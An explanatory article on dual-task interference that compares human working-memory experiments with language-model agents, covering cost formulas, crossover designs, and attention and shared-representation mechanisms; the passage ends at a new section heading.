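# Dual-task interference in people and in AI agents

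## What does it mean for an AI agent to do two tasks at once?

Dual-task interference is the drop in performance on one or both tasks when someone does them together instead of separately. Psychologists have long used it to study the limits of attention and memory. AI researchers have recently begun running similar experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The subject matters in practice because AI agents built on these models seldom have only one thing to do.

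A company might ask a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits software largely on its own, to fix a bug that locks some users out of their accounts and to report any security problem it comes across along the way. Fixing the bug is the primary task, and reporting is the second task. The fix could suffer because the agent spends its effort on a suspicious file unrelated to the lockout, or because it starts repairing a flaw that it should only have reported. The reporting could suffer because the agent reads the flawed lines without recognizing the flaw, or recognizes it but leaves it out of the final message forty steps later. The agent may also raise a false alarm, which means reporting a problem that does not exist.

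False alarms make the reporting duty hard to score. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), a benchmark of 265 cases, credits a finding only if it explains what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition the code violates. Even so, agents often wrote nearly identical findings for a flawed change and for the developers' fixed version. A convincing report is therefore little evidence of detection unless the same agent does not report the same problem in the fixed code.

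An agent's silence about a bug is also ambiguous. OpenAI instructs GPT-5.1, in its coding agent Codex, not to fix unrelated bugs but says it "may mention them" to the user at the end, so the model can leave them out without breaking a rule. A missing report could come from a limit on what the model can handle or from the model following its instructions, and the transcript of a single run often won't show which.

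### The dual-task experiment

In the standard design, the subject does task A alone, task B alone, and then both together, and the experimenter scores performance in all three conditions. *Strategy and Optimization in Human Information Processing* (Sperling and Dosher, 1986) formally defines the combined condition. Every trial contains material from both tasks and requires a response to each, and the material for one task varies independently of the material for the other. Without this independence, the coding agent's two tasks would partly be one task. For example, if the security flaw were always in the same function as the bug, finding one would lead the agent to the other.

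This definition does not require the two tasks to happen at the same instant. Sperling and Dosher illustrate it with a high school curriculum, in which a single "trial" lasts for years.

They also warn against confusing this design with a search for one of several possible targets. An agent that looks for any of ten kinds of vulnerability will do worse than an agent that looks for one kind, but so would an ideal detector with unlimited capacity, because every extra kind adds another chance to mistake something harmless for a vulnerability. This drop in performance is therefore not evidence that two tasks compete.

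The usual measure of interference is the dual-task cost, which an experimenter works out separately for each task:

dual-task cost = (single − dual) / single

Here "single" is the score on a task alone and "dual" is the score on the same task in the combined condition. In an invented example, an agent works through 100 code repositories, each with one bug and one security flaw. It fixes 80 bugs when asked only to fix bugs, and reports 60 flaws when asked only to find flaws. When asked to do both, it fixes 72 bugs and reports 30 flaws.

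- Bug fixing: (80 − 72) / 80 = 0.10, a cost of 10%.
- Security reporting: (60 − 30) / 60 = 0.50, a cost of 50%.

A cost of zero means the second task made no difference, and a negative cost means the subject did better when doing both tasks. *Acute Salivary Biomarker, Cognitive, and Tennis Performance Responses to Tennis-Specific Exercise*, a study of tennis players, uses the same formula and treats the cost as missing when the single-task score is zero, because the formula would require dividing by zero. Other fields reverse the subtraction. In *Measuring treatment effects on dual-task performance*, Plummer and Eskes (2015) write losses as negative numbers, so the same loss can have opposite signs in different papers. The sign also has to be flipped for measures where a lower number is better, such as response time.

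A percentage can also hide an improvement that matters in practice. Plummer and Eskes, who work with patients relearning to walk, point out that people need to walk at least about 0.8 meters per second to get around in the community. A treatment that speeds up walking both with and without a second task may lift a patient over that threshold while leaving the relative dual-task cost unchanged. Likewise, if a newer model reports 90 flaws alone and 45 while fixing bugs, its cost is still 50%, but it catches one and a half times as many flaws as the older one did.

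The single-task score also has to come from the same task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested whether models keep to a formatting rule while they answer other questions, and found that performance on the questions fell too. Its most dramatic result is a fall from 93% to 27% for OpenAI's o4-mini on school math problems. But the 93% is for one problem at a time without the rule, and the 27% is for three chained problems with it. The formula gives a dual-task cost of 71% for these scores, and an unknown part of that comes from the chaining.

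### Why one score is not enough

Sperling and Dosher explain the trade-off between two tasks with the example of a student who wants to take two overlapping classes. Class A runs from noon to three and class B from two to four. Each exam covers the lectures evenly. The student can leave A for B at any time but cannot go back, so the only choice is when to leave.

| Leaves class A at | Exam score in A | Exam score in B | Cost in A | Cost in B |
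|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 67% | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 2:24 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 2:30 | 83% | 75% | 17% | 25% |
| 3:00 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

These rows lie on a straight line when A is plotted against B, with each point gained in A matched by a loss of a point and a half in B. Psychologists call such a plot a performance operating characteristic. The idea comes partly from economics. *On the Economy of the Human Processing System* compares a person doing several tasks to a manufacturer making several products.

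The student and the timetable are the same in every row. Yet an examiner who saw only the results in class A could report a loss of anywhere from zero to a third, and would wrongly conclude that the interference had gone away if the student began leaving at three instead of two. Removing the interference would take a timetable in which the classes did not overlap, so that the student could score 100% in both. A change of priorities therefore moves the student along the line, whereas the whole line shifts when the two tasks compete more or less.

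Plummer and Eskes make the same criticism of rehabilitation research. A patient who walks more slowly while doing mental arithmetic may do the arithmetic worse than before, just as well, or better by shifting attention to it. Researchers cannot distinguish these problems by measuring walking speed alone. *The ecological approach to cognitive–motor dual-tasking* describes a study in which rugby players reacted to game scenarios while identifying tones. Their rugby did not suffer at any skill level, but their responses to the tones became slower and less accurate.

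Even when researchers tell subjects to protect the primary task, the score on the second task can be a misleading measure of the primary task's demands. Sperling and Dosher show that two primary tasks can cause the same loss on the second task while competing with it to quite different degrees. They recommend repeating the experiment under different priorities to measure the whole curve relating performance on the two tasks. *The Pattern and Loci of Training-Induced Brain Changes in Healthy Older Adults* reports an experiment that did this, in which researchers told people to put 80%, 50% or 20% of the emphasis on a set of equations and the rest on spotting visual targets. Researchers can vary the priorities of a language model in the same way by changing one sentence in the prompt.

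Studies of models that score only one of the two tasks are easy to find. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, asked five models to answer a reasoning question and carry out a second task in the same reply, but scored only the reasoning question. On math problems, the models averaged 88.3% without a second task and 88.5% when also asked to keep a sequence of three words in memory. Remembering the words may not have interfered with the math, or the models may have ignored the words. This scoring suits the paper's purpose, which is to see how the presentation of a question affects the answer, but it cannot show whether the two tasks compete.

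Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, scored the answers to both tasks, and their results show why this is worth doing. They asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 how many identical items a string contained. The model counted reliably up to about 95 items when counting was its only task, but only up to about 63, a third fewer, when it also had to follow a chain of pointers from one entry to the next. It followed the chain correctly every time. A grid puzzle produced the opposite pattern. The counting limit stayed high, at 84, but the model solved the grid in only 65% of trials. For comparison, the counting limit was 88 with a prompt of the same length that already contained the grid's answer, and 85 when the model had only to read a passage and answer a multiple-choice question about one fact in it. Scoring the counting alone would therefore have made the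 grid seem harmless. Dai and Fan do not report the model's accuracy on the same grids alone, so the exact loss cannot be calculated. However, they set the grids at 60% of the size the model could manage by itself, which makes a real loss likely.

### Models, contexts and agents

A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls. Apart from what it learned in training, it can draw only on its context, which is all the text and images available to it when it produces its next output. The coding agent's context consists of the company's request, the files it has opened so far and its own earlier output.

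Many current models also write reasoning tokens, which are text for the model's own use, before they answer. A model doing two tasks can use them to keep a note, such as a reminder to mention a flaw later. These notes can be lost. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns developers that certain edits to a conversation's history cause the system to drop earlier reasoning, after which answers may get worse and the model may repeat work.

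A large language model (LLM) becomes an agent when it works in a loop. For example, the model requests a file, other software fetches it and adds it to the context, and the model selects the next step. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The software that runs the tools and manages the context is called the harness. Usage has not settled, and some engineers use a separate word, scaffold, for the instructions and tool descriptions. In the broad sense, the harness is everything in the agent except the model. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also uses the word in this sense.

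The distinction between the model and the harness affects what a test can show. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. If the coding agent forgets a vulnerability, the model may have lost track of it, or the harness may have removed the relevant file from the context.

Two features of harnesses, compaction and delegation, matter especially here. When a context fills up, the harness may compact it, replacing it with a summary from which the agent continues. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic cautions that aggressive summarizing can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. A half-noticed security flaw is one such detail. An agent can also delegate part of the work to a subagent with its own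 context. The subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

### Four kinds of "at once"

Researchers mean different things by giving a model two tasks at once. In the simplest arrangement, the model gives two answers in one reply, as in Dai and Fan's experiment, where it gives the answer to the puzzle and then the count. This arrangement is the most similar to laboratory experiments on people, because the experimenter controls both tasks and can present each one alone.

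Working agents more often have a standing duty, a rule they must follow while doing something else. For example, OpenAI's instructions for Codex require the agent to keep a plan with exactly one step marked as in progress, send the user short updates, and obey any project rules that apply to a file it changes. Some standing duties apply continuously, as a formatting rule does. Others, such as the coding agent's duty to report security problems, apply only when a particular event occurs. These depend on prospective memory, which means remembering to carry out an intention at the right moment.

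If the company never mentioned security and the agent comes across a flaw anyway, nobody has set a second task, so there is no agreed way to score it. An experimenter can test whether the agent is able to find the flaw by showing it the same code and asking for a security review. If it finds the flaw in the review but says nothing about it while fixing the bug, fixing the bug may have taken up its capacity, or it may have assumed that it shouldn't report things nobody asked about. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter also needs a condition in which the agent fixes the bug with explicit instructions to report any security flaws it notices.

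Finally, an agent can interleave several jobs in one context, each with its own tools and results. OpenAI's guide describes a small version of this, in which GPT-6.2 can send the user a question and continue with work that does not depend on the answer. With more jobs, results arrive in mixed order, and the agent has to match each result to its job. Errors in this matching may be unrelated to how difficult any single job is.

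In all of these arrangements, the model writes one token at a time, so the coding agent cannot write a line of the fix and a security report simultaneously. Doing two tasks "at once" means that both tasks share a context, or that both affect the computation that produces the next token. This sharing is enough for interference to appear, since Claude Sonnet 5 lost a third of its counting range even though it wrote its two answers one after the other. An agent and a subagent can work in parallel, but they have separate contexts, and if each has only one task, neither is doing two tasks at once.

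## Do people suffer more when both tasks are of the same kind?

If two tasks interfere because they share something, the amount of interference should depend on which tasks are paired. Someone memorizing a phone number will probably find a conversation more disruptive than a jigsaw puzzle. Psychologists call the kind of material or processing a task uses its domain, and the usual examples are verbal, spatial and numerical. Same-domain interference is the extra drop in dual-task performance when both tasks use the same domain.

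The best-known reason to expect more interference in people when both tasks are in the same domain is a theory of working memory, the small amount of information a person keeps ready while thinking. The theory began with a chapter by Baddeley and Hitch (1974), *Working Memory*, which reports ten experiments. None of them compares a same-domain pair of tasks with a cross-domain pair, so the evidence for the pattern has to come from other studies.

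### The 1974 experiments

By the early 1970s many psychologists assumed that short-term memory, which holds about as many digits as a telephone number, was also the workspace for reasoning and learning. But one patient with brain damage could repeat back only two digits and still showed no general trouble with learning or understanding. Baddeley and Hitch tried to simulate his condition in healthy students by filling their short-term memory with letters or digits while they did another task.

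In the reasoning task, a student read a sentence such as "A is not preceded by B", followed by the letters AB, and pressed a key for true or false. One or two extra letters to remember made no reliable difference (3.31 seconds per problem, against 3.20 without them). Six random digits did. Twelve students solved the same problems in four conditions:

| While reasoning, the student | Time per problem | Errors |
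|---|---|---|
| said nothing | 2.79 s | 8.1% |
| repeated the word "the" | 3.13 s | 10.6% |
| counted to six again and again | 3.22 s | 5.6% |
| repeated six random digits | 4.27 s | 10.3% |

Keeping the mouth busy with a familiar count added less than half a second. Repeating random digits instead added another second, presumably because the student had to hold them in memory, and it slowed the harder sentences (passive or negative ones) more than the easy ones. But students still answered about 90% of the problems correctly, so errors alone would have shown almost no interference. The chapter gives no error rate for the digits, so some students may also have gotten those wrong.

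Another of the experiments shows how much the instructions matter. Students heard six letters, solved one problem and then recalled the letters. Baddeley and Hitch told one group that both tasks were equally important. These students reasoned almost as fast as without the letters (3.46 seconds against 3.27), but they recalled only 3.7 of the six letters, down from 5.5. The other group learned that their reasoning times would count only if they recalled every letter. They remembered 5.0 letters, down from 5.8, and their reasoning time rose from 2.73 to 4.73 seconds. These are two points on the kind of trade-off curve that Sperling and Dosher recommend measuring. (Some of the lost letters are not due to interference at all, since students in the single-task condition recalled them immediately, without a delay.)

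The comprehension and learning experiments had a better control. Students listened to a passage or a list of words while digits appeared on a screen. They wrote down the same total number of digits in every condition, but the number they had to hold in memory at once varied. Students scored 5.9 out of 8 on questions about the passage when they only copied the digits, 5.6 when they held three at a time and 4.8 when they held six. For lists of 16 words, the corresponding recall rates were 31.8%, 31.2% and 24.8%. Holding six digits therefore reduced comprehension by 19% and word recall by 22%, while holding three had little effect.

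Six digits is near the limit of what most people can hold in memory. If reasoning, comprehension and digits all drew on one small store, holding six digits should have left hardly any room for the other task. But *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) describes the interference as "moderate but far from catastrophic".

This moderate interference came from same-domain pairs. Both the loads and the primary tasks were verbal, and Baddeley and Hitch wrote that their work had "concentrated exclusively on verbal tasks". They believed that visual memory was at least partly separate. Their evidence was experiments by the psychologist Lee Brooks, a study of their own published elsewhere, and a few others, all of which they cover in about a page. In their own study, following a moving target badly disrupted a memory task that relied on visual images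 but did not disrupt an equivalent verbal task.

The same page also contains evidence that tasks of different kinds share something. In an unpublished experiment by R. Lee, people judged whether they had seen a particular view of a familiar scene before, and they made markedly more mistakes while doing mental multiplication. The claim that same-domain pairs interfere far more appears in the chapter, but its ten experiments do not test it.

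### Why the model predicts same-domain interference

In its familiar form, the model has three parts. The central executive is a limited pool of attention that controls what the person is doing. The phonological loop holds a small amount of speech-like material, which the person keeps fresh by silently repeating it. The visuo-spatial sketchpad holds a small amount of information about shapes and locations. The 1974 chapter includes the executive and an early version of the loop, but it mentions a separate visual component only as a possibility and doesn't use the name "sketchpad".

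Two results suggested that the loop stores sounds. Students solved about 43 reasoning problems in three minutes when the letters in them sounded different, and about 40 when the letters sounded alike, as B and P do. Letters that only look alike, such as O and Q, had no effect. People also recalled fewer words from a list of five when the words had more syllables, as one would expect if they were saying the words to themselves.

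The loop also explains why three digits did so little harm. A short list fits in the loop and needs little attention. A longer list does not fit, so the executive has to help store it, which leaves less attention for reasoning. Two verbal tasks can therefore compete for both the loop and the executive. A verbal and a spatial task compete only for the executive, and may hardly compete at all if neither needs much attention. The model therefore predicts less interference between tasks from different domains than between tasks from the same domain, but not necessarily none.

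Whether a task is verbal depends on what people do with the material. A letter on a screen is a visual stimulus, but most people will silently name it, and some people name abstract patterns too. An experimenter can therefore be wrong about a task's domain.

### The crossover experiments

A crossover design pairs each of two primary tasks with each of two second tasks. Brooks's 1968 experiment is the classic example. People held in mind either a sentence or an outline drawing of a large block letter. They judged whether each word in the sentence was a noun, or whether each corner of the letter lay at the very top or bottom. They either said "yes" or "no" aloud or pointed to a printed Y or N, which required them to look for the right place on a page.

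With the sentence, people took 13.8 seconds when they spoke and 9.8 when they pointed. With the block letter, they took 11.3 seconds when they spoke and 28.2 when they pointed. Pointing was faster for the sentence, so it can't simply be the harder way to answer. Researchers use a crossover design to look for this kind of reversal. However, Brooks's experiment does not measure how much worse people do with two tasks than with one, because every condition required a response.

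Salthouse (1975) describes his earlier work, in which people did a verbal or nonverbal recognition task while holding verbal or spatial information for later recall. Interference was greatest when both tasks were verbal or both were spatial. Logie, Zucco and Baddeley (1990), in *Interference with Visual Short-Term Memory*, measured how many letters, or how complex a pattern of squares, people could remember while doing a second task. Mental arithmetic disrupted memory for letters much more than memory for patterns, while the reverse was true of a task that involved manipulating visual and spatial material. Arithmetic did slightly impair memory for patterns, which Logie et al. attributed to a small general load. When they replaced these second tasks with two that Brooks had devised, the verbal task no longer affected memory for patterns.

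In 2002 a team at the universities of Aberdeen and Bristol addressed the objection that one of the tasks may just be too hard for some people. They found the longest list of digits and the most complex pattern each student could remember, then tested the student at that level. Students memorized digits or a pattern and recalled the material after 15 seconds. They did nothing during the delay in the single-task condition and did another task in the other conditions. In the first experiment that task was tracking, which meant keeping a pen on a ladybird moving on a screen. The second experiment replaced tracking with saying "go" about twice a second. Both experiments also included a condition in which students memorized and recalled the other kind of material during the delay.

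| Held in memory | Done during the delay | Recall alone | Recall with second task | Dual-task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Saying "go" | 88% | 61% | 31% |
| Digits | Tracking | 82% | 85% | −3% |
| Digits | Recalling patterns | 82%; 88% | 81%; 79% | 1%; 10% |
| Patterns | Saying "go" | 87% | 88% | −1% |
| Patterns | Tracking | 90% | 79% | 12% |
| Patterns | Recalling digits | 90%; 87% | 86%; 85% | 5%; 2% |

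Where a cell has two figures, they come from the first and second experiments.

Saying "go" takes almost no thought, but it impaired memory for digits far more than memorizing patterns at the limit of one's ability did. Competition for the phonological loop can explain this, but difficulty can't. However, the two halves of the crossover come from different groups of students, and speech impaired memory for digits much more than tracking impaired memory for patterns. Also, no one had to remember two lists of digits or two patterns at once.

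Students also did worse when the two tasks were of different kinds. Their recall of new digits or patterns was about four to seven percentage points lower while they held material of the other kind in memory, although one of the four differences could have been due to chance.

Other researchers have found interference between different kinds of material, but its size depends on which kind is interfering with which and on how memory is tested. In *Asymmetric cross-domain interference*, remembering more verbal material steadily reduced visual memory, while remembering visual material hardly affected verbal memory. *Is working memory storage intrinsically domain-specific?* (2019) revisited an experiment that had found no interference when people remembered sounds and locations together. With up to six spoken letters and five dots, there was again no interference when people only had to recognize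 an item. Interference appeared when they had to recall the items, so a test that is too easy can miss it.

### One queue or several resources

Some theories explain interference without giving domains a central role. The most influential is the central bottleneck, which the psychologist Harold Pashler championed. As *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* explains, it divides each task into perceiving the stimulus, selecting a response and carrying it out. People can perceive two stimuli at once, but can select only one response at a time, so the second task has to wait:

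wait = max(0, (P₁ + S₁) − (gap + P₂))

Here P₁ and P₂ are the times needed to perceive the two stimuli, S₁ is the time needed to select the first response, and the gap is the time between the stimuli. Suppose P₁ is 100 milliseconds, S₁ is 200 and P₂ is 150. If both stimuli appear together, the second task waits 150 milliseconds. If the second stimulus comes 100 milliseconds later, the second task waits 50. With a gap of 150 or more, it doesn't wait.

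When a second stimulus closely follows a first, people respond later to the second, while their response to the first is largely unaffected. This delay is called the psychological refractory period. *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* reports that it occurs even when the tasks use different senses and movements, and with tasks as different as mental rotation and remembering. The bottleneck theory therefore predicts a delay for cross-domain pairs too. The delay would be longer for a same-domain pair only if that pairing made one of the processing stages take longer.

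A variant called capacity sharing holds that people select both responses in parallel, but more slowly. It predicts that the first response will also be slower, for instance when the second task becomes harder.

Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory is much closer to the working-memory model. It proposes separate pools of mental resources for verbal and spatial material, and also distinguishes between the senses and between spoken and manual responses. How much two tasks interfere depends on how many pools they share and how heavily they use them. Hazeltine and Wifall (2011), in *Searching working memory for the source of dual-task costs*, point out that interference between two response choices also depends on which stimuli go with which responses, much as interference in memory depends on domain. This is hard to reconcile with a bottleneck that affects all tasks alike.

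In time-based resource sharing, which Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos developed with Evie Vergauwe and others, memories fade while attention is elsewhere, and people restore them in the pauses. The damage depends on the share of time that the second task occupies attention:

load = (number of items × attention time per item) / total time

Eight sums that each take half a second of attention give a load of 0.4 over ten seconds. Over five seconds, the same sums give a load of 0.8 and should impair memory more. The formula does not include the domain of either task, but the theory does include the phonological loop as an extra store for verbal material, with no equivalent for visual material. This could explain why visual memory is more fragile than verbal memory in *Asymmetric cross-domain interference*, although the paper argues that current models do not predict this result.

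### What happened when the rivals designed the test together

These camps had long used different procedures, which made their results hard to compare. For *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018), supporters of three theories agreed on the experiments and registered their predictions in advance. The theories were the multiple-component model, time-based sharing, and Nelson Cowan's embedded-processes theory, in which stored items and ongoing work share a focus of attention that holds three to five things.

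Across four experiments, 192 students memorized a list of letters and recalled it ten seconds later. In the dual-task condition, they spent the ten seconds judging whether simple sums such as 3 + 5 = 8 were correct. The researchers set the length of the list and the pace of the sums to each student's limit. They varied whether students read or heard the letters, and whether they had to keep saying "ba", which prevents silent rehearsal.

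None of the three theories predicted the whole pattern of results. The multiple-component model predicted little or no loss of memory, but the losses were substantial in all four experiments: 0.73, 1.21, 1.64 and 1.32, in units of the ordinary variation between people. (The teams had agreed to count 0.8 as large.) The other two theories predicted that memory would suffer, but at the outset they also predicted that arithmetic would. Students did the sums as well as before in two experiments and only slightly worse in the two in which they heard the letters.

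Doherty and colleagues describe the sums as belonging to a different domain from the letters, so this is large interference across domains. Saying "ba" did not make students worse at these sums, which suggests that the sums needed little inner speech. The interference is therefore more likely to come from attention than from the phonological loop, although Logie, Zucco and Baddeley found that arithmetic interfered much more with letters than with patterns, as though it were partly verbal.

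In the same data, saying "ba" reduced memory for letters by 2.96 units in the first experiment and 2.00 in the second, while doing the sums reduced it by 0.73 and 1.21. A trivial verbal activity again harmed verbal memory more than a demanding nonverbal one did. This is half of a crossover. The other half would be the sums harming memory for patterns more than saying "ba" did, but nobody memorized patterns. The experiments refute the idea that different domains are nearly independent, but leave open whether sharing a domain adds further interference.

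Arithmetic may have used some of the shared capacity even though students did it no worse while remembering letters. The researchers told students to do both tasks and gave neither priority, but students had to answer the sums immediately and could recall the letters later. Cowan's side later proposed that people attend to the sums as they appear and let their memory of the letters get worse.

### Can practice remove the bottleneck?

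With enough practice, people can sometimes do two tasks together about as fast as they do them separately. In one experiment in *Simultaneous cognitive operations in working memory after dual-task practice*, six students repeatedly updated a number and a location in memory. At first, most of them were much slower when instructions for both arrived together. After 24 sessions, they could do both in the time the slower operation took by itself.

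Such results don't establish true parallel processing, because a bottleneck can survive practice without affecting response times. In the invented example above, suppose practice cuts the time needed to select the first response from 200 milliseconds to 50. The first selection now ends at 150 milliseconds, just as the person finishes perceiving the second stimulus. The second selection can start immediately, although the person still selects one response at a time. If a small change to the first task raises its selection time to 90 milliseconds, the second selection must again wait, this time for 40 milliseconds. *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* lists shortening stages as one way to eliminate interference, alongside making a task automatic and bypassing the bottleneck.

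Schubert, Liepelt and Strobach looked for a hidden bottleneck of this kind in a 2025 study described in the insurance magazine Carrier Management. For up to 12 days, people indicated the size of a circle with their right hand while saying whether a tone was high, medium or low. They became faster and more accurate with practice, but small changes to the tasks slowed them down and increased their errors. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people learn to schedule the two tasks so that they no longer interfere with each other. This explains their results well, but it is a weaker explanation for the students who updated numbers and locations, because most of that work is presumably central and there is less perception and movement to overlap with it.

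Brain recordings suggest that the schedule can vary even within one session. Den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026), in *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, reanalyzed electrical recordings from 24 people who pressed a key to report the color of a square and then classified a tone as high or low. The tone came either 300 or 1,200 milliseconds after the square. They trained a model on the long-gap trials, in which the tasks barely overlapped, to recognize three operations in each task, which they labeled encoding, central and response. They then applied the model to the short-gap trials.

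The same operations appeared when the tasks overlapped, but their order varied between trials and between people, and it predicted how quickly and accurately people did the first task. An average delay may therefore hide several ways of combining the tasks. Den Otter and colleagues see this variation as a challenge to a static bottleneck, but it is less of a challenge to the view that some steps must happen one at a time while people can choose how to arrange the rest. Their method also cannot detect additional operations, such as coordinating the two tasks, because the model includes only those that occur when the tasks are apart.

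### The pattern to look for in models

The answer for people is yes, with a general cost underneath. To find the same pattern in a language model, an experimenter needs all four pairings of a crossover design, and can summarize them in one number:

same-domain interference = ½ × [(VV − VS) + (SS − SV)]

VS is the dual-task cost to a verbal primary task when the second task is spatial, and the other pairs of letters work the same way. With speech and tracking as the second tasks, the 2002 experiments give ½ × [(31 − (−3)) + (12 − (−1))], or about 24 percentage points. That figure combines two groups of students and should not be used as a target. The important result is that both differences in round brackets are positive. If only one is, the average can still be positive just because one pairing is unusually hard.

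A model that resembles people should also meet these conditions:

- Cross-domain costs are usually smaller than same-domain ones, but they do not vanish when both tasks are demanding.
- The cost grows with the load. Three digits do little, and six reduce comprehension and word recall by about a fifth without making either impossible.
- An easy second task in the same domain can do more harm than a hard one in a different domain.
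- When one task requires immediate answers and the other requires holding something for later, most of the loss falls on what the person is holding.

The delay of the second response is harder to apply to AI models. In people, it occurs when two stimuli arrive within a few hundred milliseconds of each other, but a model that writes two answers in one reply always finishes one before the other. It is more useful to compare people and models on their accuracy in both tasks.

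## What could two tasks compete for inside a language model?

In people, two tasks can compete for a store such as the phonological loop, for attention, or for the step that selects a response. A language model has no phonological loop, and the text in its context does not fade. But Claude Sonnet 5's counting range fell by a third when it also had to follow a chain of pointers, so something connects the two tasks. The plausible candidates are the model's attention over its context, internal representations that both tasks use, the single stream of output, and priorities learned in training. These explanations predict different patterns of interference, and only some predict more interference between tasks of the same kind.

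### Attention over the context

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to move information between tokens. A transformer contains many attention heads. At each token, a head computes a query, which represents the information it is looking for, and compares it with a key for every earlier token. The comparison gives each earlier token a score, and the head turns the scores into weights:

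weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The head then takes in information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Because the weights add up to one, a token can gain weight only if others lose it.

Suppose one token, the target, holds the relevant fact, and every other token is a distractor that scores 5 points lower. With m distractors, the target's attention weight is 1 / (1 + m × e⁻⁵), where e⁻⁵ is about 0.0067. The target gets a weight of about 0.60 among 100 distractors and about 0.13 among 1,000. Its score is still 5 points higher than each distractor's, but the 1,000 distractors together get most of the weight.

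Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect score dilution in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*. The target's score lead has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens to keep its weight constant. *Softmax is not Enough* proves that every weight must shrink toward an equal share as the number of items grows if the scores stay within a fixed range. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a token needs a lead of about ln(N) to get half the weight among N tokens, which is 6.9 points for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million.

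Bansal and colleagues tested the effect by planting a one-line bug in a code repository and giving small Qwen3 models between 5 and 10,000 lines of the surrounding code. The models found the same bug much less often when they were given more code. Reasoning tokens helped with short extracts but hardly at all with long ones. These tokens get their information through the same attention, so they cannot pass on a fact that attention did not retrieve.

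So far, the reduction in the target's weight depends only on the amount of text. Distractors that resemble the target score higher and reduce its weight far more. In the example above, adding ten more ordinary distractors to the first hundred lowers the target's weight from 0.60 to 0.57. Adding ten that score only 1 point below the target instead lowers it to 0.19.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested the effect of similarity separately from that of length. They gave models a question, one passage with the answer, and enough other passages to fill a context of fixed length. Some of the other passages were filler or random Wikipedia text, and the rest were on the topic of the question but did not answer it. Accuracy fell steeply when the first few related passages replaced unrelated ones. For one model with 128,000 tokens of context, the first tenth of the replacements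 caused 58% of the total drop in accuracy. The formula predicts this pattern, because a few high-scoring distractors already dominate the sum and further ones change it proportionally less.

Attention could therefore produce same-domain interference, but "similar" here means easy to mistake for the target, which is not quite what psychologists mean by a domain. A model may confuse two lists of account numbers more easily than two verbal tasks about unrelated subjects. Performance should also drop whenever the confusing text is present, even if the model doesn't have to use it. This can be tested with a control prompt of the same length that includes the second task's material but doesn't ask the model to do the task. If performance is worse when the model also has to do the second task, dilution cannot explain the difference.

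Each attention head has its own set of weights, so one head can attend to the primary task while another attends to the second. In this way attention differs from the central executive, which is a single pool. Engineers can also change how attention works. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) studies two ways to reduce dilution, one that sharpens the scores as the context grows and one that limits part of the model to a shortlist of 256 documents.

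### Representations that both tasks use

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen, Giovanni Petri and their colleagues proposed a different explanation, originally for the limits of human multitasking. A network that learns several tasks can encode their inputs in the same internal units or in separate ones. Sharing units speeds up learning, because what the network learns on one task carries over to the others. But if two tasks share units and the network runs them at the same time, their signals mix.

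*Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) defines a task as a mapping from one kind of input to one kind of output, such as from a printed word to speech. Two tasks conflict directly if they share an input or an output. For example, reading a word aloud conflicts with naming the color of its ink because both tasks produce speech.

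Two tasks can also conflict through a third task that the network has learned. Suppose someone reads a word aloud while pointing to a patch that matches its ink color. These tasks share neither input nor output, but together they activate color as an input and speech as an output, so the learned habit of naming colors can interfere with the reading.

These rules let researchers calculate how many tasks a network can do at once by finding the largest set with no direct or indirect conflicts. Petri and colleagues trained 480 small networks on 4 to 30 tasks each. The calculated number almost perfectly matched the number of tasks each network could do together at 90% accuracy. They also showed mathematically that, under realistic conditions, the expected number grows much more slowly than the network does. Making a network bigger therefore does little to increase this number if its tasks still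 overlap.

Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, found the same trade-off in deeper networks. Their simulated drone received a GPS position and a camera image, and had to report a location from one and the type of object from the other. When the researchers forced the tasks to share more units, the network learned faster but made more errors doing both at once. When they trained it to do both together, it learned more slowly, but its representations separated and the tasks interfered less. This separation is one possible explanation of why practice helps people, alongside the shorter processing stages that bottleneck theories propose.

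The theory gives a reason to expect tasks in the same domain to interfere with each other in machines. Such tasks have more structure in common, so ordinary training should lead a network to share representations between them. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) connects this idea to the multiple-resource view of people.

Applying the theory to language models requires some care because it concerns tasks that a network carries out in a single forward pass, meaning one run from input to output. A language model makes a forward pass for each token it writes, so it can use the same units for one task now and for another a moment later. Ravi and colleagues note that running several copies of a network avoids the conflict, and a transformer does something similar when it applies the same weights separately at every position in the context. The theory therefore predicts the most interference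 when a single token has to serve both tasks, as when a model answers a question while keeping to a formatting rule, and less when the model writes two answers one after the other.

### Can a model carry several tasks in one pass?

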